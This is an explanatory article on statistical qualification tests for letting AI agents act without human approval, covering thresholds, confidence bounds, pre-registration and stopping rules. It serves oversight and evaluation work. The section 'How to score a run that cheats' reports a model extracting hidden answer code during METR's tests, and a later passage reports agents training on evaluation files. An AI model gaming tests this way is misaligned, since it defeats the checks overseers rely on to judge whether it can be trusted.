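# Pre-registered tests for letting AI systems operate without supervision: thresholds, test windows and stopping rules

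## What a qualification test for autonomy decides

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts through other software, such as by editing files, placing orders or changing server settings. An organisation that gives an agent consequential work often starts by having a person approve each action before it takes effect. A qualification test determines whether the agent may skip that approval. The operator fixes the test's pass mark, length and stopping rule in advance. Much of the statistics comes from reliability engineering and clinical trials, where people faced the same kind of decision long before there were agents. Utah has already applied a staged approval to AI systems that renew prescriptions.

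Taneja and Weber (2026) argue in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that an operator who has to confirm every consequential action will eventually switch the control off, and will then be worse protected than someone who never installed it. For this practical reason, someone has to decide when an AI system can act without approval, and on what grounds.

AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, which documents a control layer between agents and the infrastructure they try to change, describes an agent that manages capacity on a cluster of servers. The agent detects fifteen jobs waiting because the cluster has reached its limit of ten machines, and it proposes raising the limit to twenty. An engineer looks at the same readings, agrees and approves the change. A qualification test would decide whether this agent may change capacity limits without an engineer's approval.

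### Supervised operation, shadow mode and promotion

Under supervised operation, a person approves or can correct each action before it takes effect. In shadow mode, the agent works on live inputs but its outputs have no effect. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital system run in shadow mode. Radiologists and clinicians could not see what the AI had flagged, patients' care did not change, and the evaluators reviewed the outputs afterwards.

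*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* warns that old data may lack the mix of cases, the variation between images and the working routines that a system will meet in use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents: passing an offline statistical test does not imply safe behaviour under production load or on tasks that the test left out. Shadow-mode trials are not standardised, though. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found wide differences in how medical researchers name and report such trials, and no formal guidance for running them.

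Shadow mode and supervision yield different evidence. In shadow mode the cluster never grows to twenty machines, so a reviewer has to judge whether the change would have cleared the queue. Under supervision the approved changes run and their consequences are visible, but the engineer has already rejected the worst ones. In AIP's worked example, the agent makes 25 requests under supervision. Engineers deny three, two of them false alarms and one badly timed, and the other 22 succeed. Counting only executed changes gives no failures in 22, but without the engineers there might have been three in 25. Taneja and Weber make the general point that the record bounds the failure rate under review, while the operator needs to know the rate without review.

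Promotion is the decision to move a system from supervised to autonomous operation for a stated class of actions, and it depends on the class as much as on the system. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a working system for running scientific computations, the agent already reads files and edits the user's own workflow directories without asking, but every job submission still needs approval. Before allowing it to do more on its own, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, its developers would want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns against pooling the records of different action classes. For the PegasusAI agent, a long run of harmless file edits would not be evidence that it can submit jobs reliably.

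General ability is not enough to qualify an agent for autonomy either. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates what an agent can do from what current evidence justifies letting it do. He points out that organisations give employees wide powers partly because employees answer to supervisors, have professional duties and could lose their jobs, and that software does not respond to these pressures in the same way. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, describes a path from read-only shadow mode through supervised actions to a bounded loop in which the agent acts by itself. It treats promotion as a decision the operator can reverse, not as a lasting property of the model.

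### What the test counts

A trial is one countable opportunity to fail, such as an action, a case or a mile driven. For the cluster agent, it is one proposed capacity change. An incident is an outcome that the test protocol counts as a failure. Exposure is the amount of operation observed, which for the cluster agent is the number of proposals.

It can be hard to define an incident. In AIP's example, a reviewer grades the agent's first ten proposals and finds seven correct, one incorrect and two partly right (in one of these, the agent chose the right resource but underestimated the severity). That is three incidents in ten if partly right proposals count as incidents, and one in ten if they don't. AIP gives partly right proposals half credit and reports an accuracy of 80%, whereas the two incident counts would give 70% and 90%.

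The operator also needs two incident rates. The unacceptable rate is the rate at or above which promoting the system would be an error, and the target rate is a lower one at which the system should pass. Statistical methods cannot determine either rate. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for recording the joint work of people and agents, lists evidence that might inform a promotion, such as how often people override or reject the agent's work, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to each deployment and keeps a human sign-off.

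### Two errors, and a trade between them

A qualification test can pass a system whose true incident rate is unacceptable (a false promotion) or fail one whose true rate meets the target (a wrongful refusal). Both errors can happen to a careful operator, because the result of a finite test depends partly on chance.

Suppose the operator of the cluster agent has a target of 1% bad changes, considers 5% unacceptable, and passes any agent with at most three incidents in 100 trials. If the trials are independent and the true incident rate is steady, an agent at the 1% target fails this test only 1.8% of the time, but an agent at the unacceptable 5% rate passes it 25.8% of the time. If the operator instead allows no incidents in 100 trials, the 5% agent passes only 0.6% of the time, but the 1% agent fails 63% of the time.

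With the number of trials fixed, a stricter pass mark reduces false promotions but increases wrongful refusals. More trials can reduce both. Which error is worse depends on the action. If the test wrongly refuses the cluster agent, an engineer keeps clicking "approve" for some months more, which is tedious and, if Taneja and Weber are right about operators, carries some risk. Falsely promoting the agent lets bad changes go through with nobody there to catch them.

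### Why the evidence has to earn the promotion

A statistical test starts from a hypothesis and rejects it only if the data are strong evidence against it. A test for promotion should start from the hypothesis that the agent's incident rate is unacceptable, rather than assume the agent is fine and refuse promotion only if the data show otherwise.

Suppose the cluster agent makes 20 proposals and two are bad. Its observed rate is 10%, double what the operator calls unacceptable. Yet an agent with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more incidents in 20 trials about 26% of the time, so the data do not rule out a true rate of 5% or lower. An operator who started by assuming the rate was that low would therefore promote the agent. A shorter test would make promotion easier still, and with no test there would be no evidence against the assumption. If the operator instead starts by assuming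 the rate is unacceptable, the agent stays under supervision, because two incidents in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. Whoever wants the promotion then has a reason to collect more evidence.

This approach also assigns the burden of proof. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws on B. Green's 2022 study of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, which puts the burden of justification on the institution deploying the automation. An agent may therefore stay under supervision only because there is too little data, so a refusal to let it run unsupervised does not show that it is bad.

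### What 95% confidence means

If an agent's true incident rate is at or above the unacceptable rate, a test at 95% confidence will pass it at most 5% of the time over many uses. Equivalently, the evaluator can compute an upper confidence bound, which is the highest incident rate the data do not rule out at that confidence, and promote the agent only if the bound is below the unacceptable rate.

The bound takes a few steps to compute. Say the agent had three incidents in 100 trials. For any supposed true rate p, the chance of seeing three incidents or fewer is the sum of the chances of seeing none, one, two and three:

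(1 − p)^100 + 100·p·(1 − p)^99 + 4,950·p²·(1 − p)^98 + 161,700·p³·(1 − p)^97

The multipliers count the ways in which that many incidents can fall among 100 trials. At p = 3% the sum is about 65%, so three incidents would be unsurprising. The sum falls as p rises, reaching 5% at p = 7.57%. The test excludes any higher rate because it would produce a record this good less than one time in twenty. So 97 successes in 100, an observed error rate of 3%, are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7.6% at 95% confidence.

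People easily mistake this number for the chance that the next action fails. The plain estimate of that chance from the record is 3%, and a Bayesian who began by treating every rate as equally likely would put it at 4 in 102, or 3.9%. Taneja and Weber draw the same distinction for "ten clean approvals", a flat promotion rule that someone chose rather than derived. Ten clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. This means that ten trials barely separate an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails, not that the eleventh action has a one-in-four chance of going wrong.

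The share of bad agents among those promoted depends on how many bad ones enter the test, which the confidence level does not account for. So 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of promoted agents are sound. If an operator tests 100 agents that are all exactly at the unacceptable rate, about five will pass, and all five will be false promotions.

### Three published ladders

Guidance for agent developers now recommends relaxing approval requirements based on demonstrated performance, instead of setting autonomy levels only once. Developers must still decide how much performance is enough, and the published thresholds tend to have little evidence behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces one rule, promotion at roughly 95% unmodified approvals, to a single practitioner's article and notes that the threshold is not based on measurement.

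Three fuller schemes show how people write promotion rules today. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases promotion on how often a person has to correct the agent. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post on AWS's architecture blog, uses a composite score. AIP uses graded diagnoses together with a count of executed actions. All three come from people who build or sell such controls. They show what those people propose, but none reports how agents behaved after promotion under its rule.

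| Ladder | Evidence | Length | Condition for acting without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Share of outputs that a person corrected | Windows of N outputs, N unspecified | Fewer corrections than three windows earlier, a rate under a ceiling (unspecified), and human authorisation |
| AWS | Weighted score from 0 to 100 | Last 50 actions | 76 to execute and modify, 96 for full access with audit only afterwards |
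| AIP | Diagnoses graded by a reviewer | Last 50 verdicts, plus a running total of executions | 92% and 50 executions; 97% and 100 executions for the top level |

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent moves separately for each skill from observing, to working in a sandbox, to writing drafts that a person approves, to autonomy. The test requires the agent's correction rate to be below a ceiling and lower in the later window than in the earlier one. Read literally, the second requirement fails an agent that needed no corrections in either window. An agent can also meet it by chance. With windows of 20 outputs and a true correction rate that stays at 10%, the later window has fewer corrections about 39% of the time. The test therefore has to rely mainly on the ceiling, but the scheme specifies neither the ceiling nor the window size.

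AWS's score combines accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%), with a separate minimum for safety so that a high average can't hide a poor safety figure. To enter a tier, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the tier's range for the whole window. However, the score doesn't measure the incident rate. If accuracy means the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with full marks on everything else scores 96 with an accuracy of 84, or eight wrong results in 50 actions. Operator rejections would lower the safety figure, so the agent can reach 96 only if operators let most of those results pass. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and gives no derivation for them.

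AIP's top level, which requires 97% accuracy and 100 executions, looks the most like a statistical test. If this meant 97 correct out of 100, the true incident rate could still be as high as the 7.6% computed above. The actual rule is looser, because accuracy covers only the last 50 verdicts and the 100 executions are counted separately. One wrong diagnosis and one partly right one in 50 give exactly 97%. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 9.1% if only the wrong diagnosis counts as an incident, and 12.1% if both do. These figures are not rates of harmful changes, because the verdicts grade the agent's diagnosis, and AIP notes that an engineer may rightly approve a change whose diagnosis was somewhat off.

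The engineer stops approving requests before the agent reaches the top level. Under AIP's default settings, approval becomes automatic at 92% accuracy and 50 executions, as long as the request satisfies a written safety policy. An agent with four wrong diagnoses in 50 meets that threshold, but this record doesn't rule out a true error rate of 17.4%. An administrator can still restrict a particular resource. In the worked example, the administrator restricts capacity changes, then lifts the restriction after reviewing six months of history, when the agent's accuracy is 93%.

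## What is written down before the test starts

A strict pass mark protects the operator of the cluster agent only if nobody changes it after results come in. The usual safeguard is pre-registration, in which the operator writes the test's rules into a dated protocol before seeing any results and files it where any later change would be visible.

Pre-registration comes from clinical trials. A drug trial measures many outcomes, so a sponsor who chose the main one afterwards could often find one that favoured the drug. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to enter a trial in a public registry by the time they enrol the first patient, as a condition of publication.

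Researchers who study AI agents use simpler methods to record when they wrote their plans. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to train agents, used a hash of its plan (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file), timestamped by two outside authorities. The plan for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is in a public code repository, in entries dated before the runs they govern.

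### What can go wrong without one

Suppose the operator decides to promote the cluster agent if it makes at most one bad change in 100. An agent with an unacceptable 5% rate of bad changes passes that test 3.7% of the time. The agent then makes three bad changes, and the operator decides that three is tolerable. If the operator would always have accepted up to three, the test was in effect a looser one, which a 5% agent passes 25.8% of the time. Dropping two of the bad runs as unrepresentative loosens the test in the same way.

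Redefining incidents does similar damage. If half of the agent's bad changes are partly right and the operator stops counting those, an agent with a 5% incident rate has a measured rate of 2.5% and passes 28% of the time. Extending a failed test also makes a false promotion more likely. If the agent fails on its first hundred changes and the operator then judges it only on a second hundred, the chance of a false promotion rises to 7.3%, and every further extension raises it again.

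*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) simulates how dropping runs affects a real pass rule for deciding whether a change to a coding agent is an improvement. In the basic simulation, a change with no effect passed at most 1.9% of the time. When the simulated analyst dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, such a change passed 32% of the time on a set of 72 tasks and 41% on a set of 200, so the larger set gave no protection.

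### A protocol for the cluster agent

A protocol for the cluster agent might look like this.

| Item | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent makes fewer than 5% bad changes when it sets this cluster's limit between 10 and 30 machines |
| Unit of trial | One queue problem, however many proposals the agent makes about it |
| Incident | A change that fails to clear the queue within an hour or adds machines nobody needed; an outage fails the whole test |
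| Adjudicators | Two engineers from another team, who don't know whether the agent or a colleague proposed the change |
| Aborted runs | Incidents, unless the logs show a fault outside the agent, in which case the operator reruns the trial |
| System version | Hashes of the model, prompt, tools and permissions |
| Pass rule | At most one incident in 100 trials |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 trials or six months, whichever comes first |
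| Consequences | Pass: promote. Fail: rebuild the agent. Inconclusive: keep supervising and run one fresh test |

The claim must be specific enough for a test to disprove it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that financial institutions state four things about each agent: how much it does on its own, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Each of these statements can then be tested and found false. For example, if a bank claims that people approve the agent's actions, approval logs showing that they accept everything by reflex would refute the claim.

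What counts as one trial determines how much evidence the operator has. If a cluster has the same queue problem on ten nights, the agent has faced one problem ten times. Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35 tasks across more than a thousand runs.

The choice of unit can decide whether a change passes. With one of Nguyen's candidate changes, the agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, against 97 without it, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That gain is 2.9 standard deviations of the noise from rerunning the same tasks, which chance would produce about 0.2% of the time. But tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed and fail together. With repositories as the unit, chance would produce such a gain about 4% of the time. The rule allowed at most 2.5%, so the change failed,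 although it would have met the 5% limit that many researchers use. The repository figure is the relevant one for a promotion, because the agent will work on problems it hasn't seen.

The protocol must also specify which outputs count. Weber and Taneja use consecutive outputs in windows that don't overlap, so an operator can't select only a stretch with good results or count the same output twice.

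### How to score a run that cheats

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

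METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
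| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would require them unless cheating counted as failure. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, so that choice isn't neutral either.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The case for counting cheating as an incident is even stronger in a qualification test for autonomy, because an agent that breaks the rules has done what the supervisor was there to prevent, even if it finishes the task.

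### Judges, lost runs and versions

The person who decides whether each trial was an incident may want the agent to pass. Blinding helps because an engineer who doesn't know who proposed a change, or how close the agent is to its limit, has less reason to be lenient. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends fixing the scoring guide and the blinding before anyone examines the results, and reporting how often human judges disagree. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) evaluates papers written by an autonomous research system. It required AI reviewers from at least two model families other than the system's own, which made them independent in one respect, but they were not blinded, because they were told that an AI had produced the papers.

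Independence can also fail at publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The way an operator counts aborted runs can decide the result of a test. Suppose the cluster agent makes 94 good changes and one bad one, and five runs time out. If the operator leaves out the timeouts, the record is one incident in 95 runs, with an upper bound of 4.9%, just below the unacceptable rate. If the operator counts the timeouts as incidents, the record is six in 100, with an upper bound of 11.5%.

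*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) offers a workable compromise. Its evaluators reran a trial and replaced the original when the test setup, rather than the agent, had decided the outcome. They never counted an inconclusive run as a pass. The weakness is that evaluators must judge when the setup was to blame, and they may be more likely to look for excuses after a failed run than after a successful one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* has a stricter rule, under which the researchers report every run they start and never exclude or repeat one after seeing its result.

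Excluding rule-breaking runs matters most when an operator picks the best run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares AI coding agents and reports that ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules. Five trained on the evaluation file, and the other five computed features from the batch they had to score. The best score is 0.8036 when only the first five are excluded and 0.7695 when all ten are. The exclusions barely change the main comparisons between agents.

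The operator must also record exactly which system took the test. Hsu and colleagues list the model and its surrounding software, tools, credentials and operating environment. In Nguyen's first setup, the agent software labeled tool results differently because the served model's name contained "gemma4", and this changed the text the model received. The runs still finished and received scores. Nobody could have known beforehand whether such a difference would affect the solve rate, though a later experiment detected no effect from four differences of this sort.

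### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A test that can only be passed or failed doesn't distinguish an agent that did badly from one that had too few trials. Both should stay under supervision, but the operator should rebuild the first and keep testing the second.

For the cluster agent, the operator could call zero or one incident a pass, two or three inconclusive, and four or more a failure. These are the chances of each verdict:

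| Incidents in 100 trials | Verdict | True rate 1% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass | 73.6% | 3.7% |
| 2 or 3 | Inconclusive | 24.6% | 22.1% |
| 4 or more | Fail | 1.8% | 74.2% |

An inconclusive result does little to distinguish agents at the two rates, since both produce it about equally often. If the protocol then allows one fresh test of 100 trials, judged on its own, the 1% agent's overall chance of passing rises to 91.7%, while the 5% agent's rises only to 4.5%. This works because the operator set the limit of one retest in advance. Later sections cover how to set the pass mark and how to allow for more frequent checks.

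Published protocols differ in how they treat results between a pass and a fail. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), which tests fast decision-making programs, defines failure and strong success numerically and calls everything else partial success. Failure includes any result where the data can't rule out zero improvement, even a promising result from too small a sample. The plan for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics* is more useful to an operator because, when a result is neither a pass nor a clear negative, the researchers must name the obstacle and state what would remove it.

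İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, drew a similar distinction based on power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. The two main tests had power of 72% and 83% if the effects were as large as they had first appeared, but only 16% to 38% if they were half that size. İşcan therefore committed in advance to describing a weak result in the expected direction as "failed to confirm" rather than "refuted".

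### One fresh test for each discovery

İşcan was studying how small code models repair programs that have failed their tests. An earlier experiment had turned up two effects that nobody had planned to test. Starting again from scratch worked better than showing the model its failed code, and showing the failed code worked better when the prompt also listed the tests it had failed.

An effect noticed while looking through results may be a fluke, so İşcan allowed each one only one new pre-registered test, using only newly generated programs. Both effects held up. Starting again solved 25 problems that the retry missed and missed 7 that the retry solved. For listing the failed tests, the split was 21 to 3. The net gain was 18 out of 290 in both cases, the same as in the earlier experiment.

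However, the new test used the same problems. On 60 other problems, each net gain was only one. İşcan considers that sample too small to confirm or refute the effects, so it remains unclear whether they extend to new problems. Likewise, an operator who notices that the cluster agent does well on weekday queues should test this on new weekdays, not on the same records.

### When the protocol turns out to be wrong

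Pre-registration stops people from changing a measure to suit the results, but it can't make the measure a good one. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop searching because the results are useless. Its registered measure compared how often an agent answered after four or five failed searches in a row with how often it answered after one or two. But an agent that tends to answer late also scores well, because failures accumulate over time. A simulated agent that decided when to answer based only on elapsed time scored +0.5.

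Zhang and colleagues replaced the measure with one that compares agents at the same step. They had devised it after seeing results, so they tested it again on 300 questions they had never used. The four open models they ran unaided still showed no sign of stopping because of useless results, but a rule that forced the models to stop after five useless results in a row had the expected effect.

The test cases can also be unrepresentative of the tasks the agent is meant to do. Nguyen's unchanged agent solved 20% of its local runs but scored 6% on the hidden tasks of the competition it was built for. An operator who relied on the local figure would have badly overestimated its performance in the competition.

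The protocol needs a rule for deviations because no plan can anticipate every problem. Changes made before there are any results are the least worrying. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics*, for example, amended its plan after a model provider rejected one of its settings, but before the affected runs.

Changes to the plan are harder to defend after people have seen data, though some are unavoidable. The plan for *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) was to review 200 episodes in which an agent had broken down, but the archive held only 106, so the researchers reviewed them all. They had already seen pilot data and reported the change as a deviation.

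A change to the plan is more troubling when nothing forced it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had planned five counted runs, not including a pilot. After seeing the results of three, the researchers decided to count the pilot and cancelled the last run. They checked that the pilot had used identical instructions, models and settings, but they still replaced a run whose result nobody could know with one that had already finished.

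İşcan's handling of a similar problem is a better example to follow. An automatic check for reused outputs flagged 34 of 7,000 records, which turned out to be separate runs that had happened to produce identical text. İşcan relaxed the check in a dated amendment and reported the original failure alongside the amended verdict, so readers can decide which to accept.

The rule for the cluster agent could require someone outside the team to approve any deviation, and require the operator to record the date, the reason and the results known at the time. If the provider withdraws the model after 60 trials, the test ends as inconclusive and the replacement model starts from zero trials.

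## Choosing the threshold

A pass rule sets how many trials to run and how many incidents to allow. The operator can calculate both numbers after choosing an unacceptable incident rate, a target rate, and limits on the chance of passing a system at the unacceptable rate and of failing one at the target rate.

A coding agent might update the outside software libraries that a company's product relies on. An update counts as an incident if it breaks the product or introduces a known security flaw. Taneja and Weber propose a tolerance of 2% for this kind of change, which the operator adopts as the unacceptable rate. The operator sets the target rate at 0.5% and accepts at most a 5% chance of each error. The unacceptable and target rates are both stricter than the cluster agent's because a bad library can reach every customer.

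### Why one rate is not enough

Many requirements contain a single figure, such as "no more than 2% bad updates". If the same rate is used as both the rate that should pass and the rate that should fail, the chances of a wrong pass and a wrong failure add up to 100%, as Truett (2013) explains in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for people who plan US military tests. For example, if 2% of an agent's updates are bad, a test with a 5% chance of passing that agent has a 95% chance of failing it.

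In Truett's example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time. Testers run it 50 times and want no more than a 10% chance of accepting a system that fails this often, so they can allow only one failure. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass that test 28% of the time. The testers have limited the risk of accepting a bad system without checking how often the test would reject a good one.

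### The operating characteristic curve

The operator can see how likely good and bad agents are to pass a test by calculating the chance of passing at every possible incident rate. A plot of these chances against the true rate is called the test's operating characteristic curve. Manufacturers use such curves to decide whether to accept a batch of parts after inspecting a sample.

The calculation extends the earlier sum for three incidents in 100 trials to any number of trials n and any number of allowed incidents c. It uses the binomial distribution, which applies if every trial has the same chance p of an incident and no trial affects another. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, the chance of passing is

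P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n − k)

If the test allows no incidents, the chance of passing is just the first term, (1 − p)^n. For an agent at the unacceptable 2%, this falls below 5% once n reaches 149. But an agent at the 0.5% target has only a 47.4% chance of passing 149 trials, so the operator would refuse more than half of such agents.

Allowing one incident helps, though the test then has to be longer to keep out the 2% agent. With 236 trials, that agent has a 0.85% chance of no incidents and a 4.09% chance of exactly one, which gives a 4.94% chance of passing. The same sum for an agent at the target is 67.0%. Each row below shows the shortest test that keeps false promotion at or below 5%:

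| Incidents allowed | Trials | Chance that an agent at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47.4% |
| 1 | 236 | 67.0% |
| 2 | 313 | 79.3% |
| 3 | 386 | 87.0% |
| 4 | 456 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 523 | 95.0% |

Only the test with 523 trials meets both limits. Its chance of false promotion is 4.99% at a true rate of 2%, and its chance of wrongful refusal is 4.97% at a true rate of 0.5%. Using 525 trials would lower the chance of false promotion to 4.88% but raise the chance of wrongful refusal to 5.05%, which is over the limit. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the general method, which is to choose two points on the curve and solve for the number of trials and the number of allowed failures.

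The curves for the shortest and longest tests differ most for good agents:

| True incident rate | Passes with 0 incidents in 149 | Passes with up to 5 in 523 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.4% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 22.4% | 57.5% |
| 1.5% | 10.5% | 20.4% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

An agent with a true rate of 1% passes the longer test slightly more often than not. Neither a pass nor a fail counts as an error, because 1% lies between the two rates the operator chose. An operator who doesn't want to promote a 1% agent would need to set a lower unacceptable rate before the test.

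### What a stricter test costs

The number of trials depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the operator raises the target from 0.5% to 1% and keeps everything else the same, the test needs about 1,570 trials to separate the target from 2%, three times as many as before. It allows up to 22 incidents.

Cutting the chance of false promotion from 5% to 1% increases the original test from 523 trials to about 800, with up to seven incidents allowed. The limits on false promotion and false refusal don't have to be equal. An operator who accepts a 13% chance of refusing a good agent could stop at 386 trials. Truett notes that many US military tests accept a 20% chance of rejecting a system that exactly meets its requirement, because testing is expensive. He wants the people in charge to know both the risk and the cost of reducing it.

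An operator who checks the record as it grows can often decide sooner, as a later section shows for the same two rates. Either way, minor updates and new major versions of a library need separate tests, as do file edits and job submissions.

### Where the unacceptable rate comes from

This arithmetic gives no reason to set the unacceptable rate at 2% rather than 1% or 4%. Taneja and Weber suggest 10% for actions such as editing documentation and tests, 5% for ordinary shell commands, and 2% for changes to business logic or dependencies. They call this grouping a proposal, and their released software still applies one default to every class that can qualify. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, require a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy but leave engineers to set the marks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety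 Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for release criteria that depend on autonomy, along with the sensitivity of the setting and the system's capabilities.

An operator can base the unacceptable rate on human performance. Suppose the engineers who now update the libraries cause an incident in 1.5% of updates, and the operator would tolerate an agent up to half a percentage point worse. The unacceptable rate is then 2%. Statisticians call the extra half point a non-inferiority margin. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* fixes such margins before testing an agent's new version, and compares that version with a reference version on the same tasks so that neither gets an easier set.

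The human incident rate is also an estimate. If the engineers caused six incidents in 400 updates, their observed rate is 1.5%, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. If their true rate is near the bottom of that range, an agent with a rate just under 2% causes incidents about three times as often. An operator who wants to use a human baseline therefore has to measure human performance about as carefully as the agent's, on comparable work.

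Human performance may also be the wrong standard. Tuan and Sanyal point out that under Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law a bank is liable when its software misses a match against a sanctions list. Such a bank might need an absolute limit on missed matches, however often its clerks used to miss them.

Costs can also set an absolute limit. If an engineer's review costs $60 and a bad update costs $3,000 to fix, review pays for itself only when more than 2% of updates are bad. This assumes that the engineer catches every bad update. If the engineer catches only half, review prevents half the damage and the break-even rate rises to 4%, so a less reliable agent can run without review before total costs increase.

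### From a rate per action to a budget for a quarter

A low failure rate per action can still produce many incidents. Suppose the library agent will make 1,000 updates a quarter. At the 0.5% target, the operator should expect about five bad updates, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. Taneja and Weber use the same figures to warn against treating a limit per action as a guarantee for the whole system. They advise an operator who has a limit on failures for the quarter to calculate the limit per action from it.

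If the operator wants at most a 10% chance of any bad update in a quarter with 1,000 updates, the highest acceptable rate p satisfies (1 − p)^1000 = 0.9. This gives a rate of about 0.0105%, or roughly one bad update in 9,500. Excluding a higher rate at 95% confidence takes about 28,400 trials without an incident, which is more than seven years of supervised operation at that volume.

To limit the chance of any incident over a period to 10%, the operator needs about 28 incident-free trials for every action the agent will take in that period, however many actions that is. Few operators could collect that much evidence before the agent or the product changed.

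A budget that allows some incidents is far easier to test, so being able to undo mistakes reduces the evidence an operator needs as well as the damage. If engineers can reverse a bad update within minutes, the operator might accept up to ten bad updates a quarter and want a 90% chance of staying within that number. The highest tolerable rate is then about 0.70%, and about 425 trials without an incident would rule out a higher rate.

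### How IDx-DR qualified

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation, and it went through a test of this kind. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports how it performed in ten primary care practices in 2017.

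The trial had separate thresholds for sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of other people whom it correctly clears. The investigators set an unacceptable level and a target for each:

| | Unacceptable | Target | Planned patients | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 149 with the disease | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
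| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 682 without it | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

To succeed, the system had to beat both unacceptable levels, each with at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass. The investigators planned for at least an 85% chance of passing each threshold if the system was at its target. (That the trial needed 149 patients with the disease, the same number as the 149 clean updates above, is a coincidence.)

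The practices enrolled 900 people, and the investigators could fully analyse 819 of them. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated from these counts because they come from a statistical model specified in advance. The protocol had provided for an effort to recruit people at higher risk partway through the trial, and the specificity model also corrected for this.

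According to the abstract, the system exceeded an endpoint of 85% sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval began at 81.8%. The trial therefore ruled out the unacceptable sensitivity of 75% but did not show that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The evidence on specificity was stronger because the entire confidence interval was above the target.

The trial met many of the requirements of a good protocol. IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end. There were no interim analyses. Forty people lacked a complete reference diagnosis, so the investigators also calculated the worst case, in which IDx-DR was wrong about all of them. In that case, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was still above 75%.

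The system could not produce a result for another 33 people because of poor images, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed cases, the system detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83.2%. That is below the target, but the target was not the level the system had to beat.

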